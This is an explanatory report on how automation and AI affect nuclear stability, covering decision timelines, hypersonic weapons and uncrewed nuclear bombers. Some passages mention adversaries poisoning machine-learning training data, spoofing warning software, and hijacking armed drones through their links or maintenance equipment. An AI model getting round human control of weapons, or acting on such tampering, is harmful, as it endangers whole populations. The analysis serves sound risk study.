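# Autonomous machines in nuclear weapons systems: speed, endurance, the removal of human instruction and the risk of a first strike

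## Nuclear forces, first strikes and machine autonomy: the background

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It requires weapons, as well as the sensors, people, procedures and communication links that warn a government of an attack and carry its orders to the forces. Specialists call this supporting system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Machines have done part of its work since the 1960s. Some of them are autonomous, meaning that once activated they perform a task without further human input. Advances in computing have increased the number of tasks such machines could take on, and researchers disagree about whether a nuclear force that relied on them more heavily would make nuclear war more likely.

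### Why a secure second strike discourages attack

A first strike is a nuclear attack made before the other side has used nuclear weapons. Strategists worry most about a counterforce attack, which targets the victim's nuclear weapons and their command system, because it might leave the victim unable to retaliate. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling set out the condition under which neither side has reason to try one. He wrote that the balance is stable "only when neither, in striking first, can destroy the other's ability ..." (quoted in Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future*, 2019).

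Suppose a state owns 200 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 180 of them. The remaining 20, with the means to order and deliver them, are the state's second-strike capability. An attacker who expects to lose 20 cities in retaliation gains very little from surprise. But if only one warhead would survive, an attacker might accept losing one city in a crisis where war already looks probable. The victim can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to fire before its weapons are destroyed. One side's vulnerability therefore gives both sides a reason to strike first, and a government that finds a way to threaten its rival's weapons can make itself less safe.

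First-strike stability exists when neither side would gain enough from striking first to be tempted to do so, even in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats it as the core of the looser term "strategic stability". In his account, war can still happen in a stable balance, but only if someone deliberately chooses it.

The temptation to strike first depends on what governments believe, which may differ from what their weapons can do. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, point out that a state may see a rival's spending on AI, even outside the nuclear field, as a future threat to its second strike, and may take destabilising precautions before the technology works or exists. They also argue that a dominant power weakens a lesser rival's deterrent when it uses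 AI to improve its nuclear forces, but that a weaker power doing the same may restore the mutual vulnerability that keeps both sides cautious.

Nuclear war could also begin without anyone judging that a first strike would be to their advantage. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green distinguish two ways this could happen, accidental and inadvertent escalation, and machines could contribute to either. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never intended because of a malfunction, human error or a loss of control over its forces. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts intentionally without knowing that it is crossing a line its adversary cares about.

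### The chain from warning to delivery

A nuclear force responds to a sign of attack in four stages: warning, decision, transmission of orders and delivery. All four already use automation, but to very different degrees.

Warning begins with satellites and radars. In the United States, these sensors feed semi-automated systems that detect and track possible missile launches, while human operators interpret the results and assess the threat (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). Human interpretation matters because a sensor can register the heat of a rocket engine, but telling a test from an attack may require knowledge of the political situation, which the sensor cannot provide.

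The decision falls to a national leader or a small group, who must judge whether the warning is genuine and how to respond. They may have very little time if their plans include launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads arrive. So far, computers have served as advisers at this stage. During the Cold War, the Soviet leadership had the KGB develop a program called VRYAN, which compared American and Soviet strength so that leaders would know when they needed to strike first.

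The transmission of orders is more automated. An American network that came online in 1968 carried emergency messages to forces in the field. A person had to start it, but it could then send the message even if an attack destroyed the command centres. The Soviet Union had an automated network for broadcasting battle orders and reportedly also built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for passing launch authority to duty officers if the leadership had died.

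Delivery is the most automated stage and the least controversial. After launch, an intercontinental missile guides itself to a target that people assigned beforehand. It does this by measuring its own acceleration and, in some designs, by sighting the stars. Automation also makes it faster to assign targets. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, but the analyst Bruce Blair reported in 1996 that either country could restore its wartime targets in about ten seconds. He added that Russian missiles launched without a flight plan would revert to those targets automatically.

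Nuclear delivery involves two kinds of machine, and autonomy means something different in each. A launch platform is the submarine, aircraft or vehicle that carries and releases a nuclear weapon and can normally return. A delivery vehicle is the missile, bomb or torpedo that takes the warhead to its target and does not come back. Delivery vehicles have long been uncrewed, and few observers object because people decide to release them. Launch platforms have historically had crews. Horowitz and colleagues see a fundamental difference between the two because a platform can go on patrol. A government that sends out an uncrewed bomber with nuclear weapons has nobody on board to keep physical control of them, and must rely on its radio links and the onboard software. A few designs have features of both kinds of machine. A delivery vehicle that can loiter while it waits for permission to attack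 shares some of a platform's dangers, and Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, has raised concerns of this sort.

### Rules, learning and the human loop

Nearly all the automation in that chain follows fixed rules. Engineers specify what the machine should do in each situation, in the form "if this, then that". Airline autopilots and nuclear power stations use the same method. It can be very reliable in predictable settings but often performs badly in situations its designers did not foresee.

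In machine learning, software derives patterns from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. A program might examine thousands of sensor recordings and learn which features accompany a missile launch. This helps when the rule is too intricate to write down. But nuclear warning poses a particular problem, because there is no collection of recorded nuclear attacks to learn from. Developers would have to train the system on simulated attacks, as Horowitz notes in his 2026 article, and nobody could be sure that a real attack would resemble them. An adversary might also tamper with the training data or design signals to fool the finished program. On these grounds, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green judged in 2019 that machine learning was too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control.

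A system can be autonomous without using machine learning, and can use machine learning without being autonomous, though people often confuse the two. A missile's guidance is autonomous but may use no machine learning. A machine learning program that only highlights suspicious radar tracks for an analyst has hardly any autonomy.

A machine's autonomy depends on the role people play in its operation. A human is "in the loop" when the machine cannot act until a person commands it to. A human is "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while a supervisor watches and can intervene. A human is "out of the loop" when the machine acts for some period without supervision. These labels describe individual tasks better than whole weapons. For example, the crew of a missile silo is in the loop for the launch but out of the loop during the flight.

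Having a person in the loop does not guarantee that the person is really deciding. At the start of the Iraq War in 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing, but they believed incorrect information from their automated radar. US Army investigators partly blamed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence suggests it is wrong.

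### Two kinds of error and the always/never dilemma

A warning system can produce false positives or false negatives. A false positive is a report of an attack that is not happening, as when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches in 1983. A false negative is a failure to detect a real attack. Designers can usually make one error less likely, and the other more likely, by changing how much evidence the system needs before it raises an alarm, so the choice is partly strategic. A state whose submarines would survive any attack can wait for better evidence, while a state that might lose everything in the first half-hour has more reason to fear missing an attack. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on work published in 2018 by the China specialist Lora Saalman, report that American officials worried first about false positives and Chinese officials about false negatives.

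The same tension, which the political scientist Scott Sagan called the "always/never" dilemma, runs through the whole chain. Governments expect their nuclear organisations always to be ready to launch immediately and never to allow an accidental or unauthorised launch. Sagan thought it effectively impossible to meet both demands in full. A lock or a second signature helps prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch but may delay an authorised one, and a quicker procedure does the reverse. Automation involves the same trade-off. It can give leaders more time to think by cutting the steps between an order and a launch, but somebody might have noticed a mistake at any of the steps it removes.

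How a government resolves the dilemma probably depends on how safe it feels. Horowitz expects states that are highly confident in their second-strike capability to avoid dangerous uses of AI, and states that fear for their forces to accept more risk. If he is right, the most dangerous automation will tend to appear where the nuclear balance is already least stable. He deduces this prediction from states' incentives, using the Soviet case as his main illustration, and says that the evidence to test it does not yet exist.

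### Four properties claimed for autonomous machines

Writers on the subject credit autonomous machines with four properties that might matter to a first strike.

- **Speed.** Faster processing could give leaders more minutes to examine a warning, or it could convince a rival that it must fire before a quicker opponent disarms it.
- **Endurance.** An uncrewed bomber or submarine that stays out for months is harder to destroy at its base, although machines with the same stamina might also follow an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles.
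- **Consistency.** Fixed software does not get tired or frightened, so it may avoid some of the errors that lead people to misread a warning, but it will repeat any error of its own whenever the same input arrives.
- **Independence from instruction.** A machine that needs no further order could retaliate after its government had died, which makes killing that government less attractive, and could also carry on with an attack that nobody any longer wanted.

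Speed, endurance and the removal of human instruction can each stabilise or destabilise the nuclear balance, so general claims that AI does one or the other are hard to believe. The effect depends on where in the chain the machine is used and on what the rival believes about it.

### What is publicly known in 2026

The American military now uses AI widely, but apparently not much in its nuclear forces. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future*, and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear integration was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said the Pentagon was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. The only nuclear application they named was cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Their judgment is informed, but they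 are outside analysts describing one country's priorities, and the Pentagon could still be doing a good deal of work on nuclear integration even if it is a low priority.

In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks in missile warning, according to Agahi. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Evidence that it was in development does not establish that it is in service.

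The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, proposes a more ambitious system in its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies with answers due on 24 September 2026. The office wants software that combines satellite images, radar, video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats, and that displays new data within five seconds, preferably two. Alerts should carry a confidence score and work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, or automatically. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places the project in missile defence, where crews with too few interceptors must decide quickly what to shoot at. The proposal does not amount to a plan for automating nuclear decisions, but a picture of missile threats built for missile defence could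 readily inform those decisions.

Evidence from inside the nuclear command is weaker. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a polemical article of June 2026, cites contractors' job advertisements. General Dynamics wanted an AI engineer to simplify command and control at US Strategic Command, which operates the American arsenal, and Lockheed Martin wanted a researcher at the command's Nebraska headquarters to bring AI into the deterrence mission. The article concludes that integration is well under way, but the advertisements are evidence only that contractors expect to do such work. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi, describes AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning. This description is consistent with the advertisements but about as vague.

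The public record is poorer still for other countries. Boulanin and colleagues found in 2020 that all the nuclear-armed states had made AI a priority, but official sources gave little detail about their plans for using it in their nuclear forces. They expected adoption to be slow and steady. Six years later, Horowitz still thought it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on stability. Governments keep nearly all the relevant details secret, including which programs run in the warning centres, what data they were trained on and how often they are wrong. Such details do not always become clear with time. Researchers still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it, even though it had bunkers and rockets, which are much easier to find than a change in software.

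## Speed: how machines change the minutes available for a nuclear decision

A faster machine can give a leader more time to decide only if it shortens a step that now takes up some of that time. Bruce Blair, a critic of launch on warning and a former launch officer for American Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), gave the most detailed public account of how the minutes would be used in an American response to a Russian missile attack.

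### The American timeline

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, starts the clock at the moment of the Russian launch.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the hot rocket plumes and send the data to the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach |
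| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight (minutes 10–15) |
| 17–20 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity with a code, and the Pentagon's war room sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, target and unlock the missiles, and send the launch signals |
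| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president has seven minutes to deliberate. The Japan Times (2017) reported Blair's upper limit as ten. Other advisers may help little, because some fail to join the call in time, even in exercises, and those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The president may also start weighing a nuclear launch on satellite evidence alone, with radar data arriving only during the deliberation.

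Other estimates seem to allow more time because they divide the half-hour differently. War on the Rocks gives five minutes to the launch sequence and 25 to everything before it. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, puts the launch process at two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves at most 28 and 18 minutes respectively for warning and decision together. All these figures are approximations because the real procedures are secret.

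Some specialists think this kind of timeline is misleading. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, argues that a president would move back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses, and that a launch is only one possible outcome. This criticism is fair, and a president can always decline to fire, but one who wants to launch the ICBMs before the incoming warheads arrive still has to choose by about the seventeenth minute.

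### The time budget

The constraint on a state that plans to launch on warning can be written as a subtraction:

**time to decide = flight time − detection − assessment − transmission and launch**

Suppose, for illustration, that detection takes two minutes, assessment takes five, and transmission and launch together take another five. Then suppose that better computers cut each five-minute stage to two and a half minutes but do not shorten detection.

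| | 30-minute flight | 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Original process | 18 minutes to decide | 0 minutes |
| Assessment, transmission and launch halved | 23 minutes | 5 minutes |

The saving is five minutes in both cases, but it matters much more on the short flight, where it makes an otherwise impossible decision possible. On the long flight, it extends an already usable period by a little over a quarter.

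The time left after the subtraction also has to cover finding the leader, connecting the call and explaining the situation, so not all of it is spent thinking. In Blair's timeline, thirteen minutes pass between the warning teams' first report and the president's choice, and notification and briefing take six of them.

### Missiles with less distance to travel

The half-hour flight time applies to ICBMs travelling between Russia and the United States. A submarine can fire from much closer and can also shorten the flight by using a depressed trajectory, a low, flat path instead of the usual high arc. In the most extreme case, according to NTI, such a missile would reach the United States in about ten minutes. That is less than the fixed time in the illustration, and only slightly more than the time Blair allows before the president has heard the briefing.

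A depressed trajectory limits which targets an attacker can destroy. In *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated flight times, heating and loss of accuracy for the American and former Soviet submarine missiles of the time. They found that these missiles could attack bomber bases from up to about 2,000 kilometres away, and possibly 3,000. Destroying hardened targets would have required a new warhead that could manoeuvre as it came down. Such an attack would therefore have threatened parked aircraft, and presumably the people in command, more than missiles in concrete silos. It was also unclear whether Moscow wanted the capability. In *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), the CIA judged that the Soviet navy might move a few submarines closer to American targets but would still fly their missiles on standard paths.

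Missile flights between India and Pakistan are short even without a submarine launch. NTI estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes, and an Indian Pralay would reach Islamabad in less than six. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana calculated in *Early Warning in South Asia* (2003) that a flight between the two countries could take as little as 300 seconds. They also found that radars and infrared satellites would provide roughly equal warning, which would at best allow time to confirm that the signal was genuine.

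A type of early-warning radar that India has imported could determine a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch, according to Scientific American. That would leave 190 seconds of a 300-second flight. If launching missiles in response took two minutes, as NTI estimates for American ICBMs, about 70 seconds would remain to judge the warning, reach the prime minister and decide. American scientists once needed eight minutes, longer than the whole flight, to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false.

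Halving the human and mechanical delays would add perhaps another minute. Mian and colleagues concluded that any response within the time available would have to be predetermined and automatic, and that if the response were launch on warning, false alarms would create a significant likelihood of accidental nuclear war. At this distance, automation could make launch on warning technically possible, but people would still not have time to consider the decision.

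### Which steps computers can shorten

Faster detection would add little time for a decision. In Blair's timeline, detection already takes about a minute, because a satellite can detect a launch only once there is a rocket plume, and it then transmits instantly. Chambers and colleagues conclude that in a large attack, even perfect detection would provide "only additional seconds or minutes". They think the United States could reasonably prioritize reducing false alarms over getting earlier warning.

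Assessment is more promising. Software can compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or recognise the pattern of a failing sensor, as Agahi describes. Either could save analysts time and improve their answer. But the United States also looks for confirmation from two sensors that rely on different physical principles, normally an infrared satellite and a radar. The radar cannot detect a missile until it comes into view, which in Blair's timeline is ten minutes after launch at the earliest. Software cannot shorten that wait, so a government that wanted to decide sooner would have to give up the second sensor or act before its data arrived.

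People would still need time to judge the political circumstances and confer with the president. Software can place the calls and prepare the briefing, but it cannot hurry a president who has just been woken and is hearing the options for the first time.

It might make the minutes more useful, though. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that a president in the tightest scenarios would probably learn of an attack by voice or video conference, without the visual aids that officials use when a hurricane approaches. The Air Force was then leading the development of a display to provide them. The display has to be detailed enough to be accurate but simple enough for a president to absorb at once, and its data must be correct and current. If it worked, the president would still have seven minutes but would spend fewer of them working out what was happening.

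Transmission and launch are mostly mechanical, and engineers have already made them very quick. The launch order is about half the length of a tweet. In 1996 Blair gave a figure of ten seconds for retargeting, which Horowitz and colleagues repeat with an "allegedly". The figure describes the arsenals of thirty years ago, but if it was right, retargeting was already causing almost no delay before the present interest in AI began.

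Blair's figures put a rough upper limit on the time machines could still save. Initial assessment takes three minutes, sending the order about two, and the crews' work another two. Halving these seven minutes would lengthen the president's deliberation from seven minutes to ten and a half. That would be a real improvement, but some of the extra time would come from shortening checks on the order's authenticity.

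The larger gains in time may come before the launch. If intelligence agencies notice that a rival is preparing its forces, advisers can assemble and consider their options before the thirty minutes begin. Chambers and colleagues call this pre-tactical warning and regard it as one of the most valuable improvements. Software could help by searching large volumes of data for unusual military activity. But Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state preparing to strike first may look much like one that fears a strike and is preparing to launch under attack. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, add that the wording of an alert matters. A program that has detected a missile being fuelled could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch", and an analyst who reads the second phrase may stop looking for other explanations.

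Chambers and colleagues consider false alarms at this stage tolerable because the alerts would prompt planning, not a launch. This seems right as long as the other side can't see the planning. If it includes sending submarines to sea or dispersing bombers, the other side has a new reason to worry.

Many nuclear decisions would allow more time than a missile attack does. Chambers and colleagues think the most likely case is a regional war in which an adversary has already used a nuclear weapon, and the United States has hours or days to respond. Leaders would want to know what the strike had hit, what it was meant to achieve and how allies were reacting. Software that gathers this information quickly could save hours, but might save only seconds during a missile attack. Most writing about speed concentrates on the thirty-minute case, even though computers can help least there.

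### Buying time or launching sooner

Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation could give leaders more time to weigh ambiguous information by making the launch process quicker. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, similarly told ChinaTalk that AI would be hugely beneficial to early warning and detection, provided that the decision to use nuclear weapons stayed with the president.

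But a government can use a saved minute either to let the leader decide a minute later and still launch before the warheads arrive, or to launch a minute sooner and keep the deliberation as short as before. It has military reasons to prefer the earlier launch. The leader might die, or lose contact with the forces, before giving the order. A prompt strike could also destroy any enemy weapons still on the ground, which Chambers and colleagues list among the reasons for being able to act quickly. Planners may also want a margin in case something goes wrong.

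The history of the American posture gives the pessimistic reading some support. The United States adopted a launch-under-attack posture for its Minuteman missiles in 1979 and extended it to submarine missiles in the 1980s, according to War on the Rocks. Experts disagreed about the idea from the start. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it would strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, attacked it in the press (National Security Archive, 2019). The Minuteman force stayed on the same alert after the Cold War ended. This suggests that governments rarely give up a fast option, but it does not prove that they always use speed to act sooner, since keeping missiles ready is different from firing them early.

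Horowitz and colleagues infer that the ability to retarget missiles in ten seconds helped make American and Russian leaders comfortable with pointing their missiles away from each other in peacetime (the American ones reportedly at the open ocean). If they are right, automation helped make a safer arrangement acceptable. It also let either side undo that arrangement almost at once.

Speed also leaves less time to notice a mistake. Blair mentions an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. An automated relay might have avoided this error. If it had made the error anyway, crews with less time to check the message would have been less likely to catch it. Whether a faster link is safer therefore depends on whether the designers use any of the time saved for checking.

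A government's procedures would show whether it was using faster machines to gain time to decide or to act sooner. It could gain time, for example, by forbidding officers to recommend a launch until radar had confirmed the satellite report, and using faster transmission to make up the delay. A government that wanted to act sooner would shorten the conference instead. A rival would find it hard to tell which the government had chosen, because the faster equipment would look the same from outside.

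### Do hypersonic weapons shorten the warning?

Hypersonic weapons travel through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Many officials and commentators say that they leave too little time for a human decision. The political scientist Nathan Orlando makes a strong version of this claim in the journal *Survival*. As quoted by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, he says that hypersonic delivery and radar evasion cut the time for a nuclear decision to as little as three minutes. Similar fears led Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin to propose that the United States automate its retaliation.

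Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, tested the claim with a computer model. A boost-glide missile uses a rocket to accelerate a wedge-shaped glider, which then coasts through the upper atmosphere to its target. They based their glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle, and compared it with a ballistic missile on the same booster. Over intercontinental distances, the glider was slower than the ballistic missile flying a depressed trajectory, because air drag slows the glider throughout its glide while the ballistic warhead spends most of its flight in space. A glider that starts at 6 kilometres per second, which they consider typical, loses half its speed over the next 6,000 kilometres.

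An intercontinental flight time of three minutes is therefore implausible. Even if the glider never slowed down, it would need about seventeen minutes to cover those 6,000 kilometres. Friction with the air also heats its surface to thousands of degrees, and Tracy and Wright calculate that existing infrared satellites could detect it for most of the flight. They modelled one hypothetical glider, not a missile in service, but drag and heating affect every vehicle that flies fast through air.

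A figure near three minutes would make more sense for ground radar alone. Because of the Earth's curvature, a radar at sea level cannot detect an object 50 kilometres up until it comes within about 800 kilometres. At 3 to 6 kilometres per second, a glider covers that distance in roughly two to four and a half minutes. A ballistic warhead flies much higher, so radar can detect it far earlier. The satellites might therefore report a glider attack as promptly as any other, but radar confirmation might arrive too late to be useful. A state would then have to choose between losing most of its decision time waiting for both and deciding on weaker evidence from only one.

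The glider's ability to turn also makes its target harder to predict. Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, computers can predict fairly well where it will land. A glider might change course by thousands of kilometres, so the president could know an attack was coming without knowing whether its target was a missile field or Washington. Detecting a hot object is easier than establishing where it is going, which may explain why Chambers and colleagues, who judged American sensors poorly placed to "detect and characterize" such vehicles, sound more worried than Tracy and Wright.

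Slower weapons can leave even less time for a decision if they go undetected. Blair thought that stealthy Russian cruise missiles, fired from submarines off the American coast, would probably escape detection throughout their flight, leaving no time to decide before they hit. Chambers and colleagues, too, were most concerned about a cruise missile or hypersonic glider aimed at the national leadership. Better sensors would help because a few minutes' notice might let the president escape, but processing data faster would not help if the sensors had detected nothing.

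### States that can afford to wait

This arithmetic applies only if the state must launch before the enemy's warheads arrive. A state with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait for the explosions, find out who was responsible and retaliate hours or days later. Its time to decide then no longer depends on the flight time, so a faster enemy missile makes much less difference.

The United States is in this position, or was when Chambers and colleagues wrote. They described its submarines on patrol as highly survivable and its bombers as movable, given enough warning. Only its silo-based ICBMs were both easy to find and impossible to move, and a successful strike on a few of them would still leave hundreds. Successive administrations had therefore made it policy not to rely on launch on warning, while keeping the ability to do it. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin launching their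 missiles 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after the first Russian warheads have exploded.

Analysts disagree about whether a state should keep the option of launching quickly if its weapons can be fired later. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) wanted to remove launch on warning from the president's choices and base deterrence on retaliation after an attack. Chambers and colleagues argued instead that a Russian planner who could count on destroying the ICBMs in their silos might be more optimistic about a first strike, and that the possibility of a launch within minutes makes the outcome harder to predict. They also thought the United States was extremely unlikely to fire a mass of ICBMs in response to a false alarm, because staff had identified every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision.

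Chambers and colleagues' own account weakens the case for keeping the option to launch on warning. They say that Russia would almost certainly be unable to destroy a large part of the American force unless it became far better at finding submarines. Launch on warning therefore adds only a little deterrence against an attack that the submarines already deter, and it carries a small risk of a catastrophic mistake. Nobody has measured the added deterrence or the risk, and Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective. For a country with secure submarines, the argument for giving up the option seems stronger.

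Submarine crews, however, can survive an attack and still have nobody to give them an order. A president who expects to die or lose contact with the forces may therefore feel pressed to act quickly, however safe the missiles are. The Soviet Union reportedly designed Perimeter partly so that its leaders could take longer over an uncertain warning, knowing that retaliation would follow if they were killed. Blair disagrees with Chambers and colleagues about launch on warning, but they agree that the command system should be able to survive an attack. Alternative command posts and hardened communications would also let leaders wait, without requiring a machine to speed up any part of the decision.

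## Endurance: uncrewed bombers, torpedoes and cruise missiles that carry nuclear weapons

Bombers, like hidden submarines, can survive a surprise attack if they leave their airfields before the missiles arrive. The pilots' need for sleep limits how long a crewed bomber can stay in the air, but an uncrewed one could keep flying until it ran short of fuel or something broke.

No government has announced that it arms uncrewed bombers with nuclear weapons. Russia has come closest with two nuclear-powered delivery vehicles, the Poseidon torpedo and the Burevestnik cruise missile, both of which it was still developing in 2026.

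### How long an aircraft can fly without a crew

In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues put the longest B-2 bomber missions at 40 hours, citing a 2003 news report, and noted that an uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80. The uncrewed record was already much longer. Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft, had flown for two weeks in July 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Solar-powered drone stays aloft for two weeks, breaking endurance records* (2010), and for 26 days in 2018. It also holds the current record of 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes, set on a flight that ended on 28 April 2025, according to *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025), a press release from AALTO, the Airbus subsidiary that builds it. Kardoudi (2026), in *Solar plane soars to 47,600 ft, on target to fly 100 hours*, still used that flight as the benchmark in November 2026.

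| Aircraft | Crew aboard | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk, 2001 | No | 30 hours |
| B-2, by 2003 | Yes | 40 hours |
| Orion, reported in 2015 | No | 80 hours |
| Skydweller, 2026 | No | 8 days |
| Cessna 172, refuelled in flight, 1958 | Yes | 64 days |
| Zephyr, 2025 | No | 67 days |

Zephyr's record is about forty times the B-2 figure, but Zephyr could not carry a nuclear bomb. The version that flew in 2018 weighed 75 kilograms (165 pounds), according to CleanTechnica's *Airbus Zephyr Solar Powered Plane Sets New Record* (2018), whereas a B61, the bomb that American aircraft carry, weighs more than 300 kilograms. Zephyr can fly for so long because it is very light and has long wings. It needs so little power that its solar panels can run the propellers by day and also charge the batteries for the night. Any cargo would increase the power it needs, and therefore the weight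 of its batteries.

Skydweller, a much larger solar aircraft, might just be able to carry one bomb. It has a 72-metre wingspan and can carry up to 400 kilograms according to TASS's *Skydweller drone completes record 8-day flight* (2026), or 800 pounds (about 360 kilograms) according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Navy Completes 73-Hour Nonstop Flight of Solar-Powered UAS*. Its maker, Skydweller Aero (2026), says the aircraft flew for eight days and 14 minutes in April and May 2026, partly on surveillance for a US Navy exercise. A cold front then delayed its return for three days, and rough air on the way back drained its batteries. It came down in the Gulf of Mexico and sank. The company says the aircraft can stay up for 30 to 90 days or longer, but no flight has yet come close to that.

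A practical uncrewed bomber would more probably be a jet that refuelled in the air. Horowitz and colleagues estimated that such an aircraft could fly for several days before it ran short of engine lubricant or a part failed. None of the uncrewed aircraft that set the records in the table could get past modern air defences. The Cessna's flight also shows that people can stay in the air for two months if they take turns and the job is easy enough. A nuclear patrol is harder, so fatigue is still a good reason to expect uncrewed bombers to outlast crewed ones, but the realistic advantage is probably a few days rather than the two months that the headline record suggests.

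### What a longer patrol would gain

A few extra days would make a large difference to the number of bombers in the air. The number of aircraft required to keep one always on patrol is:

**aircraft needed = (time in the air + time on the ground) ÷ (time in the air − time spent flying out and back)**

Suppose the patrol area is six hours from base and each aircraft needs two days on the ground between flights. A bomber that can fly for 40 hours spends 28 of them on patrol in an 88-hour cycle, so the air force needs a little over three aircraft for each one on patrol. A bomber that can fly for 160 hours spends 148 of them on patrol in a 208-hour cycle, so the air force needs about 1.4. With thirty bombers, it could keep nine on patrol in the first case and twenty-one in the second. The real gain would be smaller because aircraft need more maintenance after longer flights.

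An attacker who destroyed the base would then miss twenty-one bombers instead of nine. This is the main argument for endurance.

The surviving aircraft would still need orders. FlightGlobal reports that controllers in Britain and the United States worked three shifts a day during Zephyr's 67-day flight. Removing the crew from an aircraft moves much of the crew's work to a building, which an enemy may find easier to hit than a bomber in flight. If a few control stations served the whole force, an attacker might try to disarm the force by destroying them. An air force could build spare stations, or it could give the bombers more authority to act alone, which would mean trusting the software more.

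A long patrol can also place weapons nearer their targets. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a government could use this to signal resolve in a crisis or to deliver its weapons sooner. A bomber flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes ten hours to reach a target 9,000 kilometres away, but only one hour if the target is 900 kilometres away. A rival that tracked the nearer bomber would have nine fewer hours to react, and might not know whether the bomber was patrolling to survive an attack or preparing to launch one.

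Where the aircraft patrol therefore matters a good deal. A bomber circling over its own country or a remote ocean gets most of the protection of being in the air without threatening anyone with a sudden strike. A bomber near an enemy's border is more exposed to air defences and gives the enemy a reason to fire early. A government that wanted endurance only for protection could keep its patrols well back. A rival could check this by watching where the aircraft flew, which is easier than inspecting their software.

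Nuclear-armed drones may appeal most to governments with fewer alternatives. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a less powerful nuclear state might see them as a cheaper, longer-range substitute for crewed bombers, although cheaper aircraft would usually be easier to shoot down. A regime that feared a coup might also prefer drones because a few trusted people could control its nuclear weapons, without aircrews who could refuse an order or join a rebellion.

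### Losing contact with an armed aircraft

A great advantage of crewed bombers over missiles is that a government can send them towards a target and then call them back. An uncrewed bomber has this advantage only while its communication link works or its software correctly handles a lost link.

The American military has lost contact with drones. In 2011 operators lost an RQ-170, a secret stealth drone, over Afghanistan, and it ended up in Iran. Iran claimed to have taken control electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. In 2017, Depp and Scharre report, a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver after its operators lost communications. These cases don't establish a failure rate for a nuclear bomber, which would presumably have better communication links and more safeguards. But if the RQ-170 had carried a nuclear weapon, the weapon would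 have ended up in hostile territory, and the two governments would have disagreed about how it got there.

Designers must decide in advance what an aircraft should do when its link fails. It could fly home, which is sensible in peacetime, but an enemy that knew this rule could jam the link and send the bombers back to base just before attacking the base. It could stay on patrol, armed and beyond anyone's control. It could also carry on to a target, and then a broken radio might start a nuclear war. The choice is another form of the always/never dilemma. Better software does not remove it, because the aircraft's systems often cannot distinguish the loss of its headquarters from enemy jamming or a failed antenna.

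Horowitz and colleagues note that, beyond jamming, an intruder could enter through the communication link or plant malicious software in the equipment that ground crews use for maintenance. A person on board might notice strange behaviour and physically disconnect the system, but a drone has nobody to do that. Cutting the link would close one route for an intruder but make recall impossible. In the worst case they describe, which they consider less likely, a third country takes over an armed drone and uses it to attack someone else, so that the victim retaliates against the drone's owner.

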